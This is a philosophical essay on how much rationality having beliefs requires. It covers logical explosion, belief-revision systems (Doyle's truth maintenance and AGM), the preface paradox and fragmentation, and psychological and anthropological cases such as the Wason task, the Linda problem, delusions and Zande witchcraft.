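### From one contradiction to anything at all

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence there is. Logicians call this result explosion, and it takes only two steps to prove:

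1. It is Tuesday. (accepted)
2. It is not Tuesday. (also accepted)
3. It is Tuesday or the moon is made of cheese. (from 1)
4. The moon is made of cheese. (from 2 and 3)

Any other sentence could take the place of the one about the moon. A system that accepted everything its commitments implied would therefore accept every sentence as soon as it accepted one contradiction. Its answers would no longer distinguish what it accepts from what it rejects, so an interpreter could learn nothing from them.

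People have inconsistent beliefs without believing that the moon is made of cheese, so some logicians conclude that explosion misrepresents good reasoning and have built "paraconsistent" logics that block it, often by rejecting the step to line 4. But accepting classical logic doesn't oblige anyone to infer line 4, because implication doesn't determine how someone should change her mind. A person who notices that she accepts both 1 and 2 will normally stop using them as premises until she has found out what day it is. This tendency to remove tensions protects her ability to draw consequences.

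### 138 propositions and the age of the universe

A system could avoid inconsistencies by checking that each new commitment is consistent with the old ones before accepting it. The textbook method is a truth table, which has a row for each way of making the basic sentences true or false. A set of sentences is consistent if all its members are true in at least one row. A table for n basic sentences has 2^n rows, so three sentences need eight.

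Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, worked out how far an ideal computer could get with this method. The computer checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe.

- A proton is about 10^-13 cm across and light travels at about 3 × 10^10 cm per second, so the computer checks about 3 × 10^23 rows per second.
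- Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10^17 seconds.
- The computer can therefore check about 1.9 × 10^41 rows.
- 2^137 is about 1.7 × 10^41, and 2^138 is about 3.5 × 10^41.

The computer could finish the truth table for 137 independent propositions but not for 138. (The article prints the crossing time as 2.9 × 10^-23 seconds, roughly nine times too long, but it uses the right number of rows per second, so the answer is unaffected.) The result hardly depends on the physical assumptions. Using the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, lowers the limit by one proposition, and a computer a thousand times faster would manage only ten more. Cherniak roughly estimates that a human mind contains 2.3 million items, such as words, facts, memories and goals.

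The calculation shows only that truth tables are a slow way to test for consistency. If the 138 beliefs are simple and unconnected, the row in which all of them are true immediately shows that they are consistent. The computer has to go through the whole table only when the set is inconsistent. Programs called SAT solvers skip huge blocks of rows and quickly solve many practical problems that have thousands of basic sentences. But no method is fast in every case if P ≠ NP, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes, is still unproven.

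Cherniak criticised a strict version of charity, on which an interpreter must treat people as perfectly consistent apart from confusions they can correct. His argument succeeds against that version, but it doesn't affect the demand that people be largely consistent.

A system can't find all its inconsistencies by comparing beliefs two at a time, though that would be easier. 2.3 million items make about 2.6 trillion pairs, which would take 84 years to check at a thousand per second. Even then, the system would miss the contradiction about the museum that shuts when a holiday falls on a Monday, because any three of those four sentences can be true together.

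### What to give up when there is no milk

After finding a contradiction in its beliefs, a system still has to remove it. The person in the earlier example believes that the shop delivered this morning and that if it delivered, there is milk, but then finds no milk in the fridge. Computer scientists and logicians have devised exact procedures for repairing such a set of beliefs.

In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that records the reason for each statement it accepts. A statement is "in" if the program currently has a valid reason for it, and "out" otherwise. Some reasons depend on the absence of other information, as when the program accepts that the shop delivered because it has no reason to think otherwise. Doyle called statements with reasons of this kind assumptions. The record for the milk might look like this:

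| | Statement | Recorded reason | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop delivered | No reason to think it didn't | in | out |
| 2 | If the shop delivered, there is milk | No reason to think the order has changed | in | in |
| 3 | There is milk | 1 and 2 | in | out |
| 4 | We can make pancakes | 3 | in | out |
| 5 | There is no milk | Someone looked in the fridge | in | in |

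Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so the program follows the recorded reasons back from them. Line 5 comes from observation. Line 3 rests on lines 1 and 2, which are assumptions, so the program picks one of them to withdraw. Suppose it picks line 1. It then records lines 2 and 5 as a reason for thinking that the shop didn't deliver. Line 1 goes out, and lines 3 and 4 go out too because they have lost their support.

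The record remains useful. If a neighbour reports that she saw the delivery arrive, line 1 has a new reason that doesn't depend on missing information. The contradiction returns, but the only assumption behind it is now line 2, so the program concludes that the order has changed.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson took a different approach in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Their theory, known as AGM after their initials, represents a person's beliefs as a deductively closed set, without recording her reasons for them, and gives rules for changing that set. The revised set must contain the new belief and must be consistent unless that belief is itself a contradiction. The person should also give up no more of her old beliefs than she needs to.

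Let "a" be "The shop delivered" and "b" be "There is milk". The person accepts "a" and "if a then b", and learns "not b". AGM revision has two stages. She first contracts her beliefs by the negation of what she has learned, which means removing enough for them no longer to imply b. She then adds "not b". There are two ways to do this without giving up more than necessary:

- Keep "a" and drop "if a then b". She ends up believing that the shop delivered but there is no milk.
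- Keep "if a then b" and drop "a". She ends up believing that there is no milk, and so that the shop didn't deliver.

Both repairs are minimal, since in each case restoring the dropped sentence would bring back b. Logic gives no reason to prefer one to the other, so AGM needs something more, such as a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the person is to give them up. Someone who has often received incomplete orders may drop the conditional, whereas someone who has heard that the driver is ill may drop the delivery.

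In AGM, if she avoids choosing between minimal repairs by keeping only what they all preserve, she is left with just "There is no milk" and its consequences. AGM treats her beliefs as deductively closed, so when she believed that there was milk, she also believed "If Paris is in France, there is milk". Because the whole closed set is open to repair, one minimal repair keeps that conditional and gives up the belief that Paris is in France. The same argument applies to any other belief that doesn't follow from "There is no milk". To lose less, she has to rank her beliefs or treat some as basic and the rest as merely derived from them.

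AGM's use of deductively closed sets limits it as a description of real systems. By explosion, a contradiction entails every sentence, so the only inconsistent closed set is the set of all sentences. AGM therefore cannot distinguish a minor inconsistency from total confusion. Doyle's program works with a finite record that can contain contradictions, but it responds only to those it has already derived.

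An interpreter who sees the empty fridge therefore can't predict which belief the person will give up, but she can still expect the change to affect his other beliefs and plans. If he stops believing that there is milk and has no other source of it, he should stop planning to make pancakes. If he still gets out the frying pan, she has reason to doubt that he gave up the belief, or that he ever had it.

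### A hundred claims and one admission

It isn't clear that every inconsistency needs repair. Makinson, one of the three founders of AGM, published the paradox of the preface in 1965. In it, an author has checked and believes every claim in her book, but she admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. The claims and the admission can't all be true, yet she seems reasonable.

Suppose that 100 claims are independent of one another and each is 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the admission that at least one is false is about 63% likely to be true. With ten claims it would be only about 10% likely, and with a thousand it would be almost certain.

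The philosopher Keith Lehrer held that we shouldn't accept that some of our beliefs are false, because doing so guarantees that our beliefs are inconsistent. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, replies that a person's beliefs are very likely to be inconsistent already, so she loses little by also accepting that some of them are false, which is probably true. He adds that the number of beliefs matters, since it would be absurd to say "One of the beliefs on this list is false" about a list of one belief.

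If the author accepts only what is at least 99% likely, she shouldn't accept the admission about 100 claims, which is only 63% likely. But with 459 claims, the admission is also 99% likely. By that standard, she should then accept 460 sentences that can't all be true. To become consistent, she would have to give up either the admission or a claim that is just as likely, with no reason to choose that claim over the others. So if belief doesn't require certainty, it can be rational to leave an inconsistency alone.

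One could object that the author should have only degrees of confidence. She can coherently be 99% confident in each of 100 independent claims and 63% confident that at least one of them is false. This removes the paradox, but an interpreter still has to decide what she accepts when she states a claim without qualification.

The author can tolerate the inconsistency because it does little damage. The chance that a valid conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that its premises are false. A conclusion from three of her claims is therefore at least 97% likely, but a conclusion that needs all 100 has no such guarantee. She can safely draw consequences from a few claims at a time, and would need every claim in the book to derive a contradiction with the preface. The contradiction about the milk, however, involves only three sentences, and she will run into it as soon as she starts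 to cook.

### Nassau Street and the railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis described an inconsistency in his beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Yet he didn't believe everything that follows from this contradiction. He explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. The belief about the street's direction was in one fragment, the belief about the railway's direction was in another, and the belief that they were parallel was in both, so no fragment contained all three. When he put the three together, he changed his mind and decided that both ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

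Fragmentation is the division of a system's commitments into separate bodies that the system does not use together. It lets an interpreter attribute inconsistent beliefs to someone without attributing every belief to him, because each fragment can be consistent and have its own consequences.

Cherniak connects fragmentation with how human memory works. On the psychological model he uses, a person can think of only about six items at once, and beliefs in long-term memory have almost no effect until she recalls them. His example is Smith, who wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty and holds a lighted match near it to see inside. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol, since he lights bonfires with matches. He knows that the match has a flame, since he wouldn't touch its tip. But he has filed the match under sources of light, so he doesn't recall that flames ignite petrol.

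Someone might say that Smith didn't believe at that moment that the match could ignite anything. Cherniak answers that we would then have to say the same whenever a person forgets or overlooks something, so people would constantly be losing beliefs and regaining them. He thinks it is simpler to say that people have stable beliefs and don't always recall them.

Dividing memory into files is also useful. Searching all of memory would take too long, and a random search would seldom find what a person needed. If she stores beliefs by subject, she can usually find the relevant ones in time, though she will miss conflicts between files. Cherniak concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality".

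Beliefs that someone is thinking about together have to meet a higher standard of consistency. The psychologist W. J. McGuire proposed that asking people to state related beliefs leads them to make those beliefs more consistent, which he called the Socratic effect. Cherniak thinks some such effect is more than a fact about human psychology. In a system whose stored beliefs are inactive, conflicts can be removed only among the active ones. If the system were no better at dealing with conflicts among active beliefs than among inactive ones, its beliefs as a whole would become too disordered to count as beliefs.

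In Cherniak's view, fragments can stop belonging to one system in more than one way. If beliefs are divided among too many small files, so few of them interact that the system no longer counts as a mind. If there are a few large files, each much more coherent than all of them together, we may do better to speak of several persons in one body. How beliefs are sorted also matters, because a system that filed its beliefs about matches by the day of the week it acquired them would miss almost every useful connection.

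These are differences of degree, but an interpreter can look for signs that fragments belong to one system. Lewis's fragments shared many beliefs, and he merged them once he compared them. Both facts are good evidence that the fragments belonged to one person. If two bodies of commitments never affected each other, even when both were relevant to the same question, treating them as one system would not improve the interpreter's predictions.

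She also needs some way to tell which fragment is active, such as the place or the topic of conversation. Otherwise she could assign every awkward remark to a new fragment and make any source of noise look consistent. Hoek treats beliefs as answers to questions and offers this account as an alternative to isolated compartments. Davidson also divided the mind into parts, to make sense of irrational action.

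### Seeing the conflict and doing nothing

Smith and Lewis didn't notice the conflict, but the philosopher Alex Worsnip bases his theory in *What is (in)coherence?* on what happens when someone does. He proposes that a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if part of having those attitudes is being disposed to give up at least one of them under full transparency. Full transparency means that the agent knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, with no self-deception or fragmentation. She need not recognise that they are incoherent. The definition also covers missing attitudes, such as the lack of an intention.

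In one of Worsnip's examples, you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her. You know that the only way to do it is to call her today, but you don't intend to call. This can easily happen if you avoid thinking about both things at once. But if you said, "I intend to tell her, the only way is to call her today, and I have no intention of calling," it would sound like a joke. Worsnip holds that someone who could say this sincerely and remain in this state wouldn't really intend to tell her friend, though she might wish to.

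Like Haugeland's condition, his account requires a disposition rather than consistency. It also explains why an interpreter needs to assume only a little about people. If Tim wants a beer and walks to the fridge, we take him to believe that there is beer in it. We assume that his attitudes fit together, but not that he is right about the fridge or has good reason to drink, since in Worsnip's version of the story he perhaps ought to be at a child support hearing.

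What, then, should we say about a system that sees a conflict and does nothing? Suppose that a warehouse robot has one state that we interpret as "Bay 4 is empty" and another that we interpret as "Bay 4 is full". It prints a warning that the two conflict, and both states remain as they were. There are several possibilities:

- The warning comes from a separate program that compares records and has no effect on the robot's planning. The conditions of full transparency then don't hold, and this is another case of fragmentation.
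- The robot has more urgent work, or can't yet tell which state is wrong. It may still have a tendency to resolve the conflict, which we can test by giving it time and a clear view of the bay.
- The warning does reach the planning program, the robot has seen the bay, and nothing prevents a change, but none occurs.

In the last case, Worsnip's account implies that at least one of the two states isn't a belief. It doesn't determine which, so we have to look at how each state affects the robot's behaviour. If the robot always sends goods to Bay 4 and never avoids it, the state we read as "full" is an unused record rather than a belief. If neither state affects what the robot does, we have no reason to call either a belief.

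This verdict looks right, but a critic could complain that it follows too easily from the theory. Whenever someone appears to hold incoherent attitudes knowingly, a defender can say that she doesn't really have them. Worsnip considers a dialetheist, a philosopher who thinks that some contradictions are true, who sincerely reports believing both p and not-p. He replies that any substantial theory of belief will imply that some people misdescribe their own beliefs. He adds that if we find her intelligible, we will also doubt that her beliefs are incoherent.

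Worsnip makes a larger concession about weakness of will. A person can be fully aware that she ought to give most of her earnings to charity and still not intend to do it. He allows that incoherence comes in degrees and that in milder cases something can block the disposition to revise. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes it harder to say when a system's failure to revise shows that it lacks the attitude.

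Grace Helton defends a weaker condition, that it must be possible, given the laws of nature, for a belief to be rationally revised. If the robot could revise its states but has no disposition to do so, those states might meet her condition but fail Worsnip's. Full transparency also requires a system to have beliefs about its own beliefs, which a dog or a simple robot may lack. For these systems, an interpreter can use Cherniak's less demanding test and see what happens when both commitments are active at once.

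Fink (2022), in *What (in)coherence is not*, argues that the definition can't assess every combination of attitudes, and that it counts an agent as incoherent merely for having a single attitude. Fullhart and Martinez, in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, offer a rival definition that doesn't mention dispositions. Roughly, attitudes are coherent if and only if it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world at the same time.

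The rival accounts seem to conflict in the case of the preface writer. Her beliefs can't all be true, so they are incoherent if coherence requires joint satisfiability. Yet she can keep them all while fully aware of them, without feeling much pressure to change any, so on Worsnip's account they may be coherent. Worsnip's example of Fabian is the reverse case. Fabian believes that women find him very attractive and also that his evidence for this is poor. Both beliefs could be true, but he can keep them only by not dwelling on the evidence, which seems to be a tension in Haugeland's sense.

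### How inconsistent is a set of beliefs?

If some inconsistency is tolerable, it would help to measure how much a system has. Logicians have proposed many measures since John Grant began classifying inconsistent theories in the 1970s. Several start from minimal inconsistent subsets, which are inconsistent groups of sentences that become consistent if any one member is removed. The three sentences that produce the contradiction about the milk form one such group.

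One can count these groups, or count the sentences that belong to at least one of them. One can also find the smallest number of sentences whose removal would make the whole set consistent. Anthony Hunter and Sébastien Konieczny proposed giving each group a weight of one divided by its size, on the view that a contradiction is worse when fewer sentences are enough to produce it. The measures give these results:

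| Set of sentences | Minimal groups | Sentences involved | Fewest to remove | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "p", "not p" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The four sentences about the museum | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 100 claims and the admission in the preface | 1 | 101 | 1 | about 0.01 |
| "p", "not p", "q", "not q" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The beliefs of the author of the preface are the most inconsistent in the table by the number of sentences involved, but the least inconsistent by the sum of weights. The number of sentences shows how many beliefs are under suspicion, whereas the weights are a better guide to how soon ordinary reasoning will run into the inconsistency. None of the four measures reflects what the beliefs are about, so a contradiction about a car's brakes counts the same as one about its colour.

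The results also depend on how we divide up what the system accepts. If we write the sentences in the last row as "p and q" and "not p and not q", there is one minimal group instead of two, and removing one sentence is enough. A logician can stipulate the list, but an interpreter of an unfamiliar system has to decide what its separate commitments are before she can count the conflicts among them.

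## How irrational can people be and still be understood?

People are the main test of the constitutive claim, because their words plainly have meaning but they often reason badly. If having content requires some degree of rationality, everyone who means or believes anything must be at least that rational. An apparent error threatens the claim only if it is a real error and serious enough to put someone below the required level. Psychologists can't mark an answer wrong until they know how the participant understood the question.

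### Four cards and a rule

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the selection task in 1966. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and the rule is "If there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other." Participants have to choose only the cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule, and there might be a D behind the 7. Turning over the 3 is pointless, since the rule allows any letter behind it.

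Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments and sorted them by type of rule. Abstract rules were like the one about D and 3, while everyday rules were about things like destinations and means of transport. Deontic rules were about what people may or must do, for example that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. For these, participants had to look for possible rule-breakers.

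| Cards chosen (or their counterparts) | Abstract rules, 104 experiments | Everyday rules, 44 experiments | Deontic rules, 80 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

These percentages leave out everyone who made a different choice, so they overstate how many people succeed. *Psychology Classics* (2012) reports that typically only 4% of all participants succeed with an abstract rule about vowels and even numbers.

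Perhaps the participants understood the rule differently from the experimenters. Stenning and van Lambalgen (2001), in *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology*, argue that explanations of the task have lacked a good account of what people take its key expressions to mean. In everyday speech, "If the shop is open, there is fresh bread" can still be true on a morning when the shop is open but has no fresh bread because the baker is ill. Someone who understands the rule about the cards in this way won't think that a single D without a 3 refutes it. The rule about beer doesn't cause this problem because nobody has to decide whether it is true, and it stays in force even when a sixteen-year-old breaks it by drinking beer.

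Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that people treat the cards as a sample from a larger world. To find out whether a rare mushroom causes a rare rash, it makes sense to examine people who ate the mushroom and people who have the rash. Examining the millions of people without the rash would waste time. Choosing D and 3 follows the same policy, which would be sensible if the rule applied to more than the four cards.

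These readings of "if" don't explain every result. Jonathan Evans found in 1972 that about 60% of people choose the correct cards when the rule has the form "If D, then not 3". Those cards are D and 3, so people can succeed by choosing the cards that the rule mentions. That looks more like a shortcut than an unusual understanding of "if".

The wrong answers do have a pattern. Ragni and colleagues compared each experiment with 10,000 simulations in which imaginary participants chose each card as often as the real ones had, but independently of the other cards. For abstract rules, the entropy of the selections, a measure of how hard they are to predict, averaged 1.32 bits in the real experiments and 1.42 in the simulations. People therefore choose cards in combination rather than just guessing about each one. Psychologists have at least fifteen theories of how people make these choices, and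 *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) describes a continuing dispute over the meta-analysis that was meant to eliminate some of them.

Some of the error probably remains even on a charitable reading. But in the typical results for vowels and even numbers, about 91% of participants turned over the card with the vowel, whose other side the rule directly predicts. Nearly everyone drew this obvious consequence, but most missed a less obvious one. This is compatible with Haugeland's condition, under which obvious consequences should be relatively easy to evoke, and with Cherniak's, which requires only some of the appropriate inferences.

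### Is Linda a bank teller?

In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

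Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 20 out of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 20 are feminist bank tellers. In general, the probability of "A and B" is never higher than the probability of A.

A charitable interpreter might suspect that participants took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, since the other option mentions feminism. That would make their answer reasonable. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, describes a test that removes this contrast by showing each participant only one of the two statements, among others to be ranked by probability. Among 86 people, the average rank was 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable. The unwanted reading can't explain this result.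 But no participant ranked both statements, so the result doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. Tversky and Kahneman also tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and more than half of the participants still answered incorrectly.

The word "probable" may mislead people. In conversation it can mean something like "plausible", and the description of Linda does make it plausible that she is a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman themselves noticed that the mistake becomes much rarer when people have to say how many women out of a hundred fit each description. People may also hear "bank tellers and feminists" as covering everyone in either group, as in "We invited friends and colleagues." In a later replication with 1,032 participants, the effect reappeared for Linda, and this ambiguity didn't explain it. The replication found no such effect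 for a second character, James.

So a charitable reading removes only part of the error, and the rest is easy to understand. People seem to judge how well the description fits instead of how probable the statement is, and the same people would laugh at the suggestion that there are more black cats than cats.

### Murdered and in hiding

Contradictory beliefs about conspiracies look like a more serious failure. In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton asked 137 students to rate several theories about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, on a seven-point scale. The more strongly students agreed that she had faked her own death, the more strongly they agreed that someone had murdered her. In a second study, 102 students who agreed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was already dead before American forces raided his house also tended to agree more strongly that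 he was still alive, with a modest correlation of about 0.2. Wood and his colleagues attributed this to a more general belief that officials were covering something up, which made both theories more attractive.

A correlation doesn't show that anyone believes both theories, although many readers took these results to mean that some people do. Suppose half of the participants give both theories a 1 and the other half give both a 3. The correlation is perfect, but every rating is below the midpoint of the scale, so everyone disbelieves both theories.

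Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, with more than 7,000 participants in four studies. They found positive correlations too, but traced them mainly to people who thought both theories unlikely. Among people who believed one of the theories, belief in it did not generally go with belief in the other.

People who give moderately high ratings to both theories may not be inconsistent either. Someone who distrusts the official account can think there is a 30% chance of murder and a 30% chance of a faked death, which leaves 40% for everything else. When people's answers are interpreted charitably, this is the weakest of the cases psychologists have used to show that ordinary people accept contradictions.

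### The impostor at breakfast

People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. Some attack the supposed impostor, but many go on living peacefully with them and show surprisingly little interest in finding the real person. Eugen Bleuler, the psychiatrist who introduced the term "schizophrenia", noted that patients who called themselves emperors or popes still did humble jobs around the hospital.

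Delusions can also clash with what patients plainly know. In *Betwixt Life and Death* (1996), Andrew Young and Kate Leafhead report their conversation with JK, a woman who said she was dead. She agreed that she could feel her heart beating. When they suggested this was evidence that she was alive, she answered that she had such feelings even though she was dead, so they couldn't be evidence of being alive.

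Some philosophers and psychiatrists conclude that delusions are not beliefs. German Berrios called them "empty speech acts", and Gregory Currie suggested that patients imagine something and mistake this for believing it. They argue that beliefs must fit reasonably well with a person's other beliefs, respond to evidence and guide action, and that delusions don't.

Lisa Bortolotti rejects this argument in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009). She compares delusions with superstitions, prejudices and the flattering views people hold of themselves. These often conflict with a person's other beliefs, survive strong evidence against them and affect her actions unevenly, yet we readily call them beliefs. Delusions are usually more extreme, but Bortolotti sees no difference in kind. She adds that many patients do act on their delusions and give reasons for them, and that a patient who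 fails to act may lack motivation rather than belief.

Her comparison defeats any rule that a belief must be well supported and well integrated, but it has less force against a minimal requirement. If a patient's remark that his wife is an impostor affected nothing else, including his feelings towards her and his answers to further questions, it would be no better a candidate for belief than a warehouse robot's unused record that a bay is full. Real delusions are seldom so isolated. Even JK drew a valid conclusion from her delusion. If she is dead and her heart is beating, then a beating heart doesn't show that someone is alive. Her listeners could follow this argument, although its premise shocked them.

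### Witchcraft in the male line

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described a different kind of case in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), based on his fieldwork in central Africa. The Azande believed that witchcraft is a substance in the belly, which sons inherit from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. They sometimes opened a dead man's body to find out whether he had been a witch. A Zande clan consists of people related through the male line, so one positive result seems to have drastic consequences:

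1. This man was a witch, and a man gets witchcraft only from his father. So his father was a witch, and so was every earlier man in the line, back to the founder of the clan.
2. Every son of a male witch is a witch. So all the founder's descendants in the male line were witches too.
3. Every man in the clan is such a descendant. So every man in the clan is a witch.

The Azande didn't think whole clans were witches. In practice, they suspected only a known witch's close relatives on his father's side. Evans-Pritchard reports that they saw the sense of the argument but didn't accept its conclusion. He thought they didn't notice a contradiction because they had no theoretical interest in the subject and wanted to know only who was harming whom at a particular time.

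Peter Winch disagreed in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964). He argued that the Azande weren't trying to build a scientific theory of witchcraft, so a European who presses their ideas to this conclusion misunderstands what the ideas are for. David Bloor, a sociologist of science, compared the case with our own use of "murderer". If a murderer is someone who deliberately kills people, bomber pilots seem to be murderers. Most people reject that conclusion by drawing a distinction, and don't feel that they have abandoned logic.

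Among the Azande, a man accused of witchcraft because a relative was a witch could say that the relative was illegitimate. The Azande also thought that witchcraft could stay "cool", or inactive, throughout someone's life. If "witch" means a person whose witchcraft is active, then all the men of a clan could inherit witchcraft substance while only a few were witches, and the contradiction disappears. It is unclear whether the Azande meant this all along or whether an interpreter has made their beliefs consistent for them.

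Either answer is compatible with the constitutive claim. The argument for a contradiction in these beliefs runs up and down many generations, so people who held them would hardly have to notice it. Evans-Pritchard could understand the Azande well enough to live by their rules. While he lived among them, he settled his own household's affairs by consulting a Zande oracle, and he found this as satisfactory a method as any other he knew.

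### Stich's challenge

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Stephen Stich raised an objection to Dennett. People fall far short of rationality and we still know what they believe, so why suppose that belief depends on rationality? For example, we can easily say that a student thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and we are often right. Stich argued that we identify other people's beliefs by their similarity to beliefs we might have ourselves. We can therefore attribute irrational beliefs too, as long as they are irrational in familiar ways.

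The objection succeeds against the view that believers must be perfectly rational. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich distinguished this view from two weaker ones: that there are certain inferences every believer must make, and that every believer must be minimally rational in Cherniak's sense. He found the last more plausible, but pointed out that it leaves plenty of room for very bad reasoning. Even if belief requires some rationality, then, whether people reason well would remain a question for psychologists.

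Dennett answered in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) with the example of a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents. A customer gives him a quarter, and he hands back 11 cents instead of 13. He may think that 25 minus 12 is 11, that the lemonade costs 14 cents or that he has handed over 13 cents. We can predict that if the customer points out the mistake, the boy will be embarrassed and give him another two cents, but this prediction treats the boy as rational. Dennett thought that there may be no fact about exactly what the boy believed when he made the mistake. To explain the mistake itself, we may have to look at how his memory or attention works.

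This reply works better for passing slips than for systematic errors. A student who defends her answer to the Linda problem seems to have a definite belief, and repeating the question won't embarrass her.

L. Jonathan Cohen went further in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). He borrowed the linguists' distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what people do with it on a given occasion. Grigoriadou (2009) explains in *A Momentary Lapse Of Reason* that performance errors come from interference such as tiredness or drink, whereas competence errors are systematic violations of the norms. Cohen argued that experiments can't reveal competence errors in ordinary reasoning, because our only basis for saying what counts as good reasoning is what people find convincing on reflection. In his view, a theory of good reasoning therefore has to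 describe the competence that people already have.

But people may still find a bad inference convincing after reflection. Some gamblers defend the idea that black is due after a run of red, and Cohen's argument seems to make this idea correct for them. He could reply that they haven't reflected enough or lack mathematical training. But if "enough" means "until they agree with probability theory", then the standard comes from something besides their own intuitions.

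### Back to the park for a branch

Davidson needs neither Dennett's nor Cohen's reply, because he doesn't count most of these cases as clear irrationality. People who believe in astrology or witches may have drawn sensible conclusions from what they take to be the evidence. In *Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985), he tells how he once walked into his neighbour's house in Princeton, thinking it was his own. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought she was being kind. When he saw the furniture, he supposed his wife had rearranged it and bought some more. He realised where he was only when he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his own. His belief was absurd, but he had fitted everything he saw into it. If he was irrational, it was because he had broken his own rule of considering other hypotheses when explanations become far-fetched.

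For Davidson, irrationality is inconsistency among a person's own beliefs, aims and principles. His example in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), adapted from Freud, is a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, he worries that the branch may be sticking out and could hurt someone. He decides that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the trouble, but he goes back anyway and returns the branch to the path.

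We explain actions by giving reasons, and the man on the tram has one, since he wants to remove a danger. That reason explains why he went back, but not why he acted against his own judgement. Socrates held that nobody knowingly acts against their own judgement, which denies that there is a problem. Medea, in the tragedy, begs her own hand not to kill her children, as if an outside force had overpowered her. That would mean she doesn't act intentionally, whereas the man does.

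In Davidson's solution, the man's desire to move the branch has two roles. It is one of the reasons he weighs, and other reasons outweigh it. It then causes him to ignore his principle of doing what he judges best, although it is no reason to reject that principle. So a mental state causes something for which it is not a reason. This is common between people. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish to have you there causes your curiosity, but it isn't your reason for being curious. Davidson infers that something similar can happen within one person if the mind has partly independent, overlapping divisions, each more consistent than the whole.

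Davidson claims that irrationality involves mental causes that aren't reasons. Alfred Mele objected that perfectly rational people have such causes too. In *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality*, Gozzano (1999) gives the example of a student who uses an acronym to remember the seven hills of Rome. Gozzano replies that Davidson's claim allows such causes to occur without irrationality. Davidson himself mentions remembering a name by humming a tune.

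On his theory, we turn a strange action into "a concealed form of rationality" if we always find a hidden purpose behind it, but if we attribute incoherence too freely, we lose the background of sensible beliefs that allowed us to say what the person thinks. Although he allows that someone can hold contradictory beliefs separately, he thinks that nothing a person said or did could justify attributing to that person the single belief that he is bald and not bald.

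Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, argues against the requirement that each division of the mind be mostly coherent. He describes a mental module, a component with its own function, modelled on the wish-fulfilling part of the mind that Freud called the id. He argues that if a component this irrational is scientifically possible, whether or not the id exists, then rationality can't be a precondition of having attitudes. A defender of Davidson can reply that such a module might influence a person's thoughts without having beliefs of its own. Gibson disputes this, but his argument depends on showing that the module's states are attitudes, which his opponents deny.

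### Can anyone test "largely rational"?

Davidson gives no figure for how rational a person must be, and counting beliefs wouldn't provide one, because the result would depend on which beliefs we counted. JK thought she was dead, but presumably also thought that her questioners were people, that they spoke English and that questions have answers. Almost everyone is overwhelmingly rational if we count all such beliefs, but hardly anyone is if we count only answers to puzzles that psychologists have chosen because people fail them.

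He also denies that the general claim is empirical. In *Mental Events* (1970), he compared it with the principle that if A is longer than B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. If three rods seemed to violate this, we would suspect the measurements or conclude that we weren't measuring length. Such a principle can have content even if no single observation can refute it. But the principle about length is exact, so we know when measurements violate it, whereas "largely rational" is so vague that a defender can call anyone we understand rational enough and anyone we don't understand too irrational.

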